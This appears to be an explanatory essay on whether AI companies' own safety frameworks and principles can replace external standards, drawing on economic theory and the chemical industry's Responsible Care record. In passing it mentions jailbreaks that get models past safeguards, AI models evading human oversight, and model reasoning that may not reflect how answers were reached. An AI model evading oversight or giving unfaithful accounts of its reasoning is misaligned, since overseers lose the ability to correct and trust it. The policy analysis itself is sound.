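# Can AI Companies' Own Principles Replace External Standards, and How Do They Shape Them?

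## What company principles and external standards are, and what it would mean to substitute one for the other

AI companies publish documents about how they will build, test and release AI. They write these documents themselves, revise them when they choose, and judge whether they have followed them. Outside the companies, legislatures pass laws on AI, government agencies issue guidance, and committees in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) agree on technical specifications. An external standard is a requirement or specification that a company must meet, or chooses to meet, but cannot change on its own. The debate over self-regulation in AI is about whether company documents can replace external standards, and how much companies' ideas shape those standards.

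Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that describes the safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. It calls the policy "a voluntary framework". New versions took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026, each with a marked-up copy showing the changes. Anthropic's board must approve changes, as VentureBeat reported when the policy first appeared in 2023, but no legislature or standards committee has to.

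The ban on social scoring in the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, is an external standard. No company may sell or use in the EU a system that rates people on their social behaviour or character if the rating leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies can lobby for a different rule, but only the European Parliament and the Council can make one, acting on a proposal from the European Commission.

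### The documents that companies write

Ethics principles are the most general kind of company principles. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced Google's on 7 June 2018, after employees had objected to its work on drone footage recognition for the US military, according to 9to5Google's *Google’s AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018). Google listed seven objectives, including social benefit, avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and four areas it would stay out of, including weapons.

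The wording of Google's AI principles left much to the company's judgement. Where a technology carried a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", an external standard that Google would interpret itself. It also declared a "willingness to adapt our approach", and in February 2025 it dropped the list of excluded uses.

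An internal engineering standard turns values into tasks for staff. Microsoft made the second version of its Responsible AI Standard public in June 2022. It has 17 goals under six principles, each with a list of things a product team must do. The requirements cover matters such as reliability, privacy and monitoring after release, and Packt's *Professional bodies and industry standards*, a textbook chapter, draws particular attention to the impact assessments required of teams. Microsoft's *Achieving our mission*, a page of its employee conduct code, includes following the Standard when developing and deploying AI. An engineer who ignores it is therefore breaking a work rule, which gives the Standard an influence on daily work that a page of values lacks, although Microsoft can still rewrite it.

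Since 2023 the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also published frontier safety frameworks. In these, a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and commits to certain steps if a model turns out to have them. The level of ability at which stronger safeguards must be in place is called a capability threshold. The idea for these frameworks came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, and Anthropic says in a text for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit that it was the first major AI company to act on it. That text compares AI to a car industry in which any new car model might unexpectedly have a dangerous ability, such as firing a rocket boost, so the developer cannot list the hazards in advance and has to keep looking for them.

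The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) limited it to catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and set technical and operational measures for each. In its strictest commitment, which also appears in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it would pause building more powerful models, delay their release, or both, if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. Anthropic has since rewritten that commitment. Similar frameworks have spread, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies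 that published or updated one in 2025 in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

Some company documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describe how a model should behave, while a safety framework describes what the company should do. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) that it had reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

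Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. The code will apply to the company's in-house MAI models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). Under the draft, models must not help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive cyber operations or try to evade human oversight. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft. The company planned to revise it towards the end of the year and use the revised version from 2027.

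A company may set aside any of its promises, but documents about model behaviour, unlike the others, can also fail when the company sincerely tries to follow them, because the model may do something else. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, as Constantin notes.

The names of these documents don't reliably indicate their status. Google described its 2018 principles as "concrete standards", Microsoft calls its internal rules a Standard, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) uses the phrase "formal framework" for a text that OpenAI writes and amends. The public promises among these documents are voluntary commitments, which companies have no legal duty to keep unless a legislature imposes one.

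### Standards and rules from outside

A formal standard is a document agreed by committee in a recognised standards body. For AI, the main international bodies are ISO and its sister organisation for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee. Their members are national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. Experts, many of them company employees, write and debate the drafts, and the national bodies vote on them. An ISO draft passes its final ballot if at least two-thirds of the votes from members taking part in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Consensus requires that no important interest group maintains its opposition on a point of substance, but it does not require unanimity. CEN and CENELEC play the same role in Europe. A company can send its people to these committees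 and win arguments there, but it cannot adopt or amend a standard on its own.

Most formal standards are voluntary, as is much government guidance. The best-known example for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (find out where a system will operate and what could go wrong), measure, and manage. NIST does not penalise organisations that ignore them. According to White's report from the 2026 AI Standards Hub Global Summit, *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, American organisations still rely on NIST's work because they face a patchwork of state laws and no federal law that covers AI across sectors.

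Regulation creates legal duties and gives an authority the power to enforce them. Legislators often write these duties in broad terms. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is too vague for an engineer to work from. Standards, which depend on law for their force, are supposed to provide the detail. White reports that some organisations in the EU complain they cannot comply with the Act effectively without the standards they were promised, so a law and its standards can depend on each other about equally.

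Certification is one form of assurance, which means checking claims about an AI system or company so that other people can rely on them. An outside auditor compares an organisation or product with a standard and issues a certificate if it passes. One standard used this way is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. A certificate is only as reliable as the measurement behind it, and for AI that measurement is often weak. Luis Aranda, an economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, told the same summit that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good".

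### How a voluntary standard gains force

Legislators can give companies a legal incentive to follow a standard without making it compulsory, by referring to it in law. In the EU, a firm that follows a harmonised standard, which European bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to meet the law. Texas took a looser approach in the AI statute it enacted in 2025. A company that finds its own violation through internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised risk framework.

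Private contracts work similarly. If a hospital buys an AI system and writes a standard into the contract, it can enforce that standard against a supplier who departs from it. When the buyer is a government, the effect can reach a whole industry. The US Department of Defense requires contractors who handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a catalogue of security measures. Firms that want this work must adopt those measures, though no statute imposes them on firms in general. Insurers have comparable leverage because they can refuse cover, or charge more for it, when a client does not follow a standard.

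Courts get involved after something has gone wrong. In a negligence case, a judge or jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. A widely used standard is evidence of what reasonable care looked like, but it is not conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court considered two tugboats that had lost their coal barges in a gale. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires. A company that followed common practice among AI developers could in principle be held liable for the same reason.

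Some of these routes are also open to a company's own rules. A customer can write a developer's published policy into a contract. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices. ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Responsible AI Principles*, an entry on a site that tracks company policies, suggests that the FTC could investigate whether Microsoft keeps its public commitments on responsible AI or has deceived people by abandoning them, but it describes no actual case. The entry distinguishes these commitments from the terms of service and privacy policies, which do bind users of Microsoft's products.

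### Six functions

Company rules and external rules are better compared by what they do than by what they are called. Six functions matter for this comparison.

- **Setting a requirement.** Someone states what a company must do, precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether it has done it. "Be socially beneficial", the first of Google's objectives in 2018, is much harder to fail than a duty to run a named test before release.
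- **Independent checking.** People who do not answer to the company examine whether it has complied. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the reason in 2023, when he told VentureBeat that a company testing its own models faces "a temptation to make the tests too easy".
- **Consequences for breach.** A company that breaks the rule loses something it cares about, such as money, a certificate, a contract or access to a market.
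- **Coverage of all relevant firms.** The rule reaches every company whose conduct could cause the harm, including those that would never have volunteered. Anthropic wrote that it was adopting its 2023 policy "unilaterally" and would like every frontier developer to have one, but it had no means of making them.
- **Stability against unilateral change.** The company cannot relax the rule by itself at the moment when keeping it becomes expensive.
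- **A say for those affected.** Users, workers and people about whom AI systems make decisions can influence the rule, and someone has to deal with their objections.

Being external does not guarantee that a document performs all six. No single company can rewrite NIST's framework, but NIST imposes no consequences for ignoring it. If no law or contract refers to an ISO standard, it applies only to the organisations that choose to adopt it.

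Company documents can partly perform some of these functions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set itself the goal of building an internal method of finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, at least as good as the combined efforts of all the outsiders in its reward programme. The method had to work on its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons by 1 January 2027. This requirement is specific and has a deadline, but Anthropic also decided how to judge success. It chose a report comparing the two sets of findings, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. Microsoft has brought more outsiders into testing. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes a new alliance with 18 universities on six continents to probe AI systems for weaknesses, though here too the company itself set up the scheme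 and reports on it.

The people affected can also have more or less of a say. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) announces a public consultation on the draft code, and OpenAI has asked the public where it disagrees with the new Model Spec. Both companies are free to ignore the answers. A standards committee must address its national members' comments, but the public may find it hard to reach the committee at all.

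The functions can also conflict. A rule that is hard to change is hard to correct, and in AI the facts change quickly. McCandlish conceded to VentureBeat that even the need for board approval could slow Anthropic's response to new safety concerns. The problem is greater for standards bodies. David Bell, who directs standards policy at the British Standards Institution, said at the 2026 summit that AI "is testing the system like nothing else ever has", according to White's report. Stability is useful when a company wants to loosen a rule for its own convenience, but harmful when everyone can see that the rule is out of date.

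### Replacing external rules, filling the gap, supplying the content

People who defend company principles may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The most ambitious claim is that company rules can replace external ones, so that legislatures and standards bodies need not act. Its defenders would have to show that companies can perform the six functions among themselves, or explain why some of them are unnecessary for AI. Anthropic's stated aims, by contrast, include a role for law. In its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic (2026) assesses itself against five goals, one of which is that AI safety should be "a universal practice backstopped by law".

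A more modest claim is that company rules can fill the gap until external ones exist. This claim compares company rules with having no rules at all, so a framework that would be a poor substitute for a statute might still do some good before one is passed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes roughly this position. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for AI legislation and then lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. This approach could fail if companies break their promises before external rules exist, for example under commercial pressure, or if the promises delay those rules by persuading legislators that the problem is already being handled.

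The remaining claim is that companies can supply the content of external rules. Developers know their systems well, and legislators and committees can work from practices that a developer has already tried. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) aimed for this, saying that the governance of AI risks should be "exportable" as well as proportional and open to revision. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management for general-purpose AI was still voluntary at the start of 2026, but a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements.

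Writing the content of a standard doesn't determine who has authority over it. If a legislature copies a company's capability threshold into a statute, the company can no longer change the threshold on its own, and a regulator may be able to punish it for crossing the threshold without the required safeguards. The copying would be evidence that companies can supply content, but not that the statute was unnecessary. The threshold itself might still be inadequate, because the company may have set it where it was easiest to meet.

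## Theory: when firms keep rules they wrote themselves

A company may know how to write a good rule for its own conduct but have no reason to keep it. Supporters of company-written rules mostly argue from what companies know, while critics mostly argue from companies' incentives, so the two sides often don't address each other's arguments.

### The case for letting developers write the rules

Writing a good rule requires knowing what can go wrong, what would prevent it and what prevention costs. In AI, a few companies have most of that knowledge, because their engineers see training data, failed tests and near misses that never reach the public. Economists of the Austrian school use the term "knowledge problem" for the difficulty of gathering such scattered, practical knowledge in one office. Kidd (2022), in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections*, argues that an industry regulating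 itself also faces this problem, but less severely than a government does.

The gap may be wider for AI than for older technologies. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a "technical deficit" in government, meaning that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones. Engineers can test whether a car engine works as its designer intended, but a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training, and customers put it to uses its designers did not foresee. This also limits what developers know about their own models, although they are better placed than legislators to find out more.

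Companies can also revise their rules faster than legislators can. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill already under negotiation. Anthropic can revise its Responsible Scaling Policy within weeks.

Speed matters most when nobody yet knows which safeguards work. A single compulsory rule can then be wrong for every developer, whereas if a dozen developers try different tests and thresholds, outsiders can compare the results. In a paper on self-regulation for India, Amlan Mohanty says one benefit of self-regulation is that it provides evidence for later rule-making. Mohanty also calls it "a comprehensive approach to risk mitigation in itself" and not just a precursor to binding rules.

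The argument from experiment supports letting companies supply the content of rules, or fill the gap until laws are passed. It gives less support to replacing laws permanently, because an experiment is supposed to end with someone adopting what worked. The argument also depends on companies publishing their results, since others learn nothing when a developer tries a safeguard, finds it expensive and quietly drops it.

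Expertise also doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. Kidd warns that industry members who regulate themselves face problems of public choice, the branch of economics that studies how people with power over rules pursue their own interests. Engineers can use the same knowledge that helps them write effective rules to write rules that cost their employer very little.

### What might keep a firm to its word

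By Mohanty's definition, a firm that breaks a self-regulatory rule may suffer bad publicity or expulsion from an industry group, but it faces no civil or criminal penalty. Firms therefore need a reason other than legal penalties to keep the rule.

Customers and staff can put some pressure on a firm to keep its own rules. A bank that buys AI services may pay more for a developer it trusts. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, notes that boycotts and protests over pollution can reduce a firm's revenue, delay its permits and make good employees harder to hire and keep. The effect on hiring and retention could matter a lot in AI, where skilled researchers are scarce. But Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that either pressure is dependable, because reputational risk affects a company only while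 the public remembers the issue, and employees who put the public's interests before the company's often suffer serious personal consequences. The protests at Google did give him some hope.

Fear of lawsuits also gives firms a reason to take care, at least where victims can show who caused the harm. It works less well for catastrophes because a company can lose no more than it owns, so a disaster costing ten times its assets threatens it no more than one that just bankrupts it. A voluntary code can even weaken the incentive by acting as a kind of insurance. Lenox observes that a firm with a poor record can cite its membership as evidence that it wasn't wilfully negligent.

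Companies may also restrain themselves to avert legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who must spend money and organise to campaign for a law. If firms do enough beforehand, consumers will decide that the campaign isn't worth it. Suppose a law would give the public protection worth 100 and winning it would cost 40. The public would net 60, so a voluntary safeguard worth slightly more than 60 would prevent the campaign. The public ends up no worse off than if it had campaigned, but the safeguard can be almost 40 weaker than the law. Firms can offer less when it is harder for people to organise.

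Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led firms to reduce their releases. If the same holds for AI, companies write their own rules partly because of the threat of legislation, which the rules are supposed to make unnecessary, and they will have less reason to keep the rules once that threat fades.

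A government may be interested in voluntary promises even when firms face no threat of stronger rules. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models a case in which officials settle for a voluntary agreement because political opposition has blocked anything stronger, and the firms that sign know this.

Some motives for self-restraint have little to do with the public good. Innes and Sam (2008) list several from the literature on pollution, including the hope of facing fewer inspections or of prompting tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. A large AI developer that already employs a safety team might welcome a strict standard because a small competitor would have to build a team from nothing.

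Private pressure and law can also work together. Wiseman (2012) analyses a government that sets a quality standard but cannot enforce it effectively, and a firm that knows a bad product may bring a lawsuit or an activist campaign. The threat of either can discipline the firm where the government alone could not. Because activists and litigants complement a public standard in this model, it provides little support for doing without one.

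### Why those incentives may fail

Most of the harm from an unsafe model may fall on people who never bought it. Economists call such harm an externality, as when a factory pollutes a river without paying for the damage to fisheries downstream. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients cannot punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere, because they are not its customers.

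One developer's restraint also makes the whole industry look more trustworthy, which benefits developers that did nothing. *The Limits of Business Self-Regulation* (1985) attributes the chronic shortage of self-regulation to this. The benefits are usually public goods, meaning that nobody can exclude those who didn't contribute, and markets supply too few such goods. Relying on self-regulation where a market has failed is somewhat ironic, because competition in the same market puts firms that regulate themselves at a disadvantage.

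A scheme's good reputation also attracts firms that want to share it. If the public can't tell members apart, a careless firm has more to gain from joining than a careful one, a problem known as adverse selection. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. As Lenox summarises the results, dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one programme, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who failed to comply. The pair offered this link as a conjecture, and with only four programmes, other differences between the industries could explain it. Still, it fits the theory, as does the record of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, which expelled nobody in its first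 decade.

Expelling members is hard on an association that depends on their fees. Nash writes that trade associations have regulated their members' environmental practices only in industries the public considers untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. In other industries, the risk of alienating members has been too great.

All these problems get worse when outsiders cannot see breaches. A customer can notice that a chatbot is rude, but not that its developer skipped a test of whether it would help someone make biological weapons, or removed the difficult questions from that test. Once a firm has gained a reputation from adopting a code, it can save money by complying less, and honest firms will struggle to prove that they still comply.

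Competitors who catch a firm breaking the rules have few lawful ways to punish it. American antitrust law generally stops firms from jointly boycotting a rival, and a firm that dislikes its punishment can leave a voluntary scheme. Robert Pitofsky, in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, defends legitimate industry rules against overly rigid readings of antitrust law, but warns that authorities will not accept "self-regulation" designed to shut out innovative rivals. An AI industry body that punished non-members would have to show that safety was its real purpose.

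### An illustration with five firms

In this example with invented numbers, five AI developers each decide whether to adopt a safeguard that costs 100. A firm that adopts it gains 30 in reputation. Legislators are considering a harsh law, and averting it is worth 200 to every firm, whether or not that firm adopts the safeguard. Each adopter raises the chance of averting the law by 0.1, which is worth 0.1 × 200 = 20 to each of the five firms.

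If *n* firms adopt, each adopter nets 20*n* + 30 − 100 and each defector gets 20*n*. A firm deciding what to do therefore faces these payoffs:

| Other firms that adopt | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | 0 |
| 1 | −30 | 20 |
| 2 | −10 | 40 |
| 3 | 10 | 60 |
| 4 | 30 | 80 |

If all five firms adopt, each nets 30, and if none does, each gets 0, so every firm is better off when all adopt than when none does. But a lone defector among four adopters gets 80. However many others adopt, a firm gains 50 by defecting, because it saves 100 and gives up only 30 in reputation and its own 20 from the better chance of averting the law. Each firm therefore defects unless breach costs it more than 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each adoption reduces legal risk by an amount worth 100 to the five firms together, but the firm that pays for it receives only 20 of that.

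Expulsion from an industry scheme wouldn't solve the problem here, because an open defector has already given up the 30 in reputation that expulsion would take away. The extra 50 has to come from somewhere else, such as a lost contract, a fine or a court judgment.

The result would also change if the reputation gain exceeded 80 or the safeguard cost less than 50, because adoption would then be profitable. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) analyses environmental programmes that reward their members with a shared reputation. Non-members cannot use this reputation, and one member's benefit from it doesn't reduce another's. Certification is meant to create the same kind of reward for AI developers, but it will only do so if buyers care about the certificate and careless firms cannot get one.

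A firm's size also affects whether it adopts. A firm for which averting the law was worth more than 700 would adopt even if nobody else did, because the one-in-ten chance of averting it that its adoption adds would be worth more than 70. This may explain why the largest companies in an industry often lead its voluntary schemes while smaller ones free-ride.

The firms could also agree that the scheme takes effect only if enough of them join. If it needs all five, each firm signs because it gets 30 with the scheme and 0 without it. If it needs four, the four members stay because each nets 10 and would get 0 by leaving, while the fifth firm gets 80 without joining. Lenox reports theory and evidence from the chemical industry for this kind of outcome, in which a critical group keeps a scheme going despite free riders. But the agreement helps only if the firms that sign it keep their promises.

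Repetition can have a similar effect. Suppose the firms face this choice every year and all abandon the safeguard for good after one breach. Breaking the rule then gains a firm 50 in the first year and loses it 30 in each year after that, so a firm will keep the rule if it values next year's money at 62.5% or more of this year's. A developer that expects the next year or two to decide who leads the industry may value the future much less than that. The threat is also odd from the public's point of view, because all five firms would drop the safeguard in response to one firm's breach.

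A firm gains more from cheating when it can hide it. If a firm falsely says it has adopted the safeguard, customers and legislators believe it, and the other four really have adopted it, then the liar gets 130 and an honest adopter gets 30. The gain from cheating rises from 50 to 100, the full cost of the safeguard. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty has to exceed 400 to deter cheating. Independent checking and consequences for breach are therefore partial substitutes, and a scheme that is weak on both is unlikely to keep firms compliant.

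The table does not include the public. Even if all five firms adopted the safeguard and averted the law, the people the law would have protected could be worse off.

### The ethical critique

The economic argument assumes that everyone knows what keeping the rule would mean. That may be true of a rule about a named test, but Mittelstadt argues that it is not true of ethics principles such as fairness.

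At least 84 initiatives had issued statements of AI ethics by 2019, and a review found that many had converged on principles much like the four classic ones of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Those four principles have had a real influence on medicine, but Mittelstadt thinks it would be a mistake to expect the same in AI, because medicine has four supports that AI development lacks.

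Doctors and their patients want broadly the same thing, even though doctors disagree about what health is, and law and professional codes oblige doctors to act in their patients' interests. An AI developer has no equivalent of the patient. Its users, its shareholders and the people its system makes decisions about may all want different things, and the company's main legal duty is to the shareholders.

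Medicine also has a long professional history, and terrible failures changed its rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the crimes of Nazi doctors, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines with no shared tradition, and they may never meet or hear of the people their design choices harm.

The third support is a set of proven methods for turning principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees, detailed policies and precedents, so a doctor rarely has to reason from "justice" directly. AI teams have much less to draw on. Two teams could both sincerely promise fairness in lending, and one might build a system that ignores applicants' ethnicity while the other builds one that corrects for past discrimination. Mittelstadt worries that agreement on the word "fairness" hides this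 disagreement until somebody has to write the software.

Finally, medicine has legal and professional accountability, and a medical board can stop a negligent doctor from practising. No board has that power over AI engineers. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that several countries do not legally recognise software development as a regulated profession and that there is no general licensing standard.

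Private hospitals and drug companies also seek profit, but Mittelstadt points out that strict regulation keeps it from overriding patients' welfare. Medical ethics therefore works partly because it is backed by law, so medicine is not a clean example of a profession governing itself by principles. Mittelstadt accepts this implication and would count AI ethics a success if it led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users.

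His paper also predates frontier safety frameworks, which go some way towards turning principles into practice but do much less about accountability.

Other critics doubt that companies mean what they say. "Ethics washing", a term modelled on greenwashing, means using the language of ethics to look responsible and keep regulators away. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, Ben Wagner (2018) linked it to "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever principles constrain it least. He argued that company ethics could be taken seriously if it met certain conditions, including outside participation, independent oversight and a stable list of standards. In *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Parviainen extends the charge to universities, describing a "virtue economy" in which large technology companies are the buyers and academic ethics labs are the suppliers.

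Accusing a company of ethics washing means making a claim about its motives, which are hard to prove. Mittelstadt observes that company pledges give policymakers a reason not to pursue new regulation. This is the most important consequence of ethics washing, and it doesn't depend on motives. A sincere pledge may discourage regulation more than a cynical one.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that companies have misused ethics to support deregulation, but she thinks some critics have overreacted. By "ethics bashing" she means equating moral philosophy with ethics boards or self-governance schemes and dismissing it along with them. In her view, ethics is inquiry into what people ought to do, and it can be used to question the schemes themselves. For example, someone can ask whether a company should have the authority to settle a question at all, or whether anyone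 should build a certain system, however carefully. Critics of ethics washing also need this kind of reasoning, because they make a moral claim when they say a company is evading its responsibilities.

That question of authority would remain even if companies kept every promise. Bowen (2019) distinguishes between accepting an industry scheme because it serves one's interests (pragmatic legitimacy) and accepting it because one judges it to be right (moral legitimacy). A safety framework might suit developers, investors and regulators even though the public had no say in how much risk it should bear in return for faster progress. Hadfield and Clark call this the "democratic deficit" of relying on industry for technical standards, and think it is as serious as government's lack of expertise.

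### Designs between self-regulation and law

Enforced self-regulation is designed to use companies' knowledge without trusting their motives. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the best-known account of it in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The state requires each firm to write rules suited to its own business. Interest groups can comment on the rules before a public agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. The firm's own compliance staff do most of the daily checking, and the agency checks that they are independent and doing their job. If the firm breaks an approved rule, the state can punish it as it would for breaking any other rule.

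Under this approach, an AI developer would still write its own safety framework but could no longer loosen it without approval. In the five-firm example, the state would impose the missing penalty of more than 50. Approval is the weak point, because an agency that lacks the expertise to write a good framework may also fail to recognise a bad one, and officials who negotiate with the same few companies every year may come to share their views.

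Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. An outcome might be a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or no unjustified discrimination in hiring. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which chooses its own methods. One overseeing banks might build machine-learning tools and require the banks to let it sample their transactions automatically. Hadfield and Clark expect competition between regulators to produce better methods than a government agency would develop.

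| Design | Who sets the goal | Who writes the detailed rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | The company or its industry | The company or its industry | The company or its industry | Customers, staff and fellow members, if anyone |
| Enforced self-regulation | The state | The company, with the state's approval | The company's compliance staff, overseen by the state | The state |
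| Regulatory markets | The state | A licensed private regulator | The private regulator, audited by the state | The private regulator; the state can act against the regulator's licence |

Hadfield and Clark first published the idea in December 2019. Clark works at Anthropic, so he has helped design a system that would regulate his own employer. A company that chooses and pays its regulator may choose a lenient one. The government's audits are supposed to prevent this, and they can when the outcome is easy to count, such as the number of fraudulent transactions. Auditors would find it much harder to compare two regulators whose job was to prevent a catastrophe that had never happened, because both would have perfect records until one failed. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for everyday harms than for the rare, extreme ones that frontier safety frameworks address. The United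 States already has a related arrangement in finance, where FINRA, a private body supervised by the government, regulates stockbrokers.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) gives a more technical view of what companies can do without the state. It considers 20 mechanisms for governing AI at inference, when a trained model is answering requests, such as checking customers' identities, filtering outputs and switching a model off. Ansari rated what each could contribute in four settings: domestic regulation, international agreement, industry self-regulation, and control by the cloud platforms and marketplaces through which customers reach models.

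Self-regulation was the weakest setting, with only one mechanism that could serve as a main lever. Another 12 could play a supporting part, four were irrelevant and three were impossible. International agreement had five main levers, domestic regulation seven and platform control ten, and none of these settings ruled out any mechanism. Ansari attributes the difference to industry groups' lack of legal power. They cannot compel a provider that declines to join, or someone who downloads an open model and retrains it to ignore its safeguards. The big vendors already use most of the 12 supporting mechanisms, so a voluntary commitment records existing practice and binds only those who sign.

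The three impossible mechanisms are all ways of proving which model is running or what computation it performed, for example with a certificate from protected hardware. A trusted third party has to verify such a proof, and companies that have to meet standards they set themselves cannot be that party.

The one lever is the practice of letting outsiders read a model's written reasoning. Because companies show this reasoning in such different forms, Ansari thinks they could agree on a common approach more easily than a legislature could impose one. However, Ansari considers the practice an adequate defence only against users of low or medium capability. A company that deploys a model can stop showing the model's reasoning, and the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

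These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second rater rechecked seven of the 20 mechanisms, but only for technical readiness, not for their place in each setting. The high score for cloud platforms is perhaps the most interesting result, since their rules are also privately written. Google's cloud platform, for instance, keeps logs of prompts and responses for 60 days for certain models, including some of Anthropic's, regardless of the developer's own data retention practice. To the developer this is an external standard, although no government wrote it. Unlike an industry group, the platform can refuse service.

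Ansari's low score for self-regulation also depends on the study's definition, which excludes consortia that set up accredited laboratories or use independent auditors. Ansari accepts that such consortia could make the three impossible mechanisms possible. The industry-run AI standards body proposed in 2026 could therefore do better than the score implies, if its checkers are independent of the companies they check.

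## What happened when other industries regulated themselves

American chemical makers, nuclear utilities, stockbrokers and aircraft manufacturers have all partly policed themselves, with varying amounts of government power behind them. No public authority enforced the chemical industry's code. The nuclear industry's inspectors work alongside a federal regulator, the brokers' organisation gets its powers from a statute, and the aviation regulator deputised Boeing's own engineers.

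### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada four years earlier, and made it a condition of membership.

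The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes set out what firms should do but not what they should achieve. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress every year and sent the results to the association with its chief executive's signature. A board member of the association called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

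King and Lenox tested the programme using the emissions that American plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their data covered 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

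Members tended to be bigger and better known than non-members, but they also polluted more for their size and branch of the industry, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. They then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because this test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The evidence of harm was therefore weak, but no test found that the programme helped.

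The whole industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over those years, so the association could have cited large reductions by its members even if the programme had caused none of them. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed outside pressure towards the firms that had not joined.

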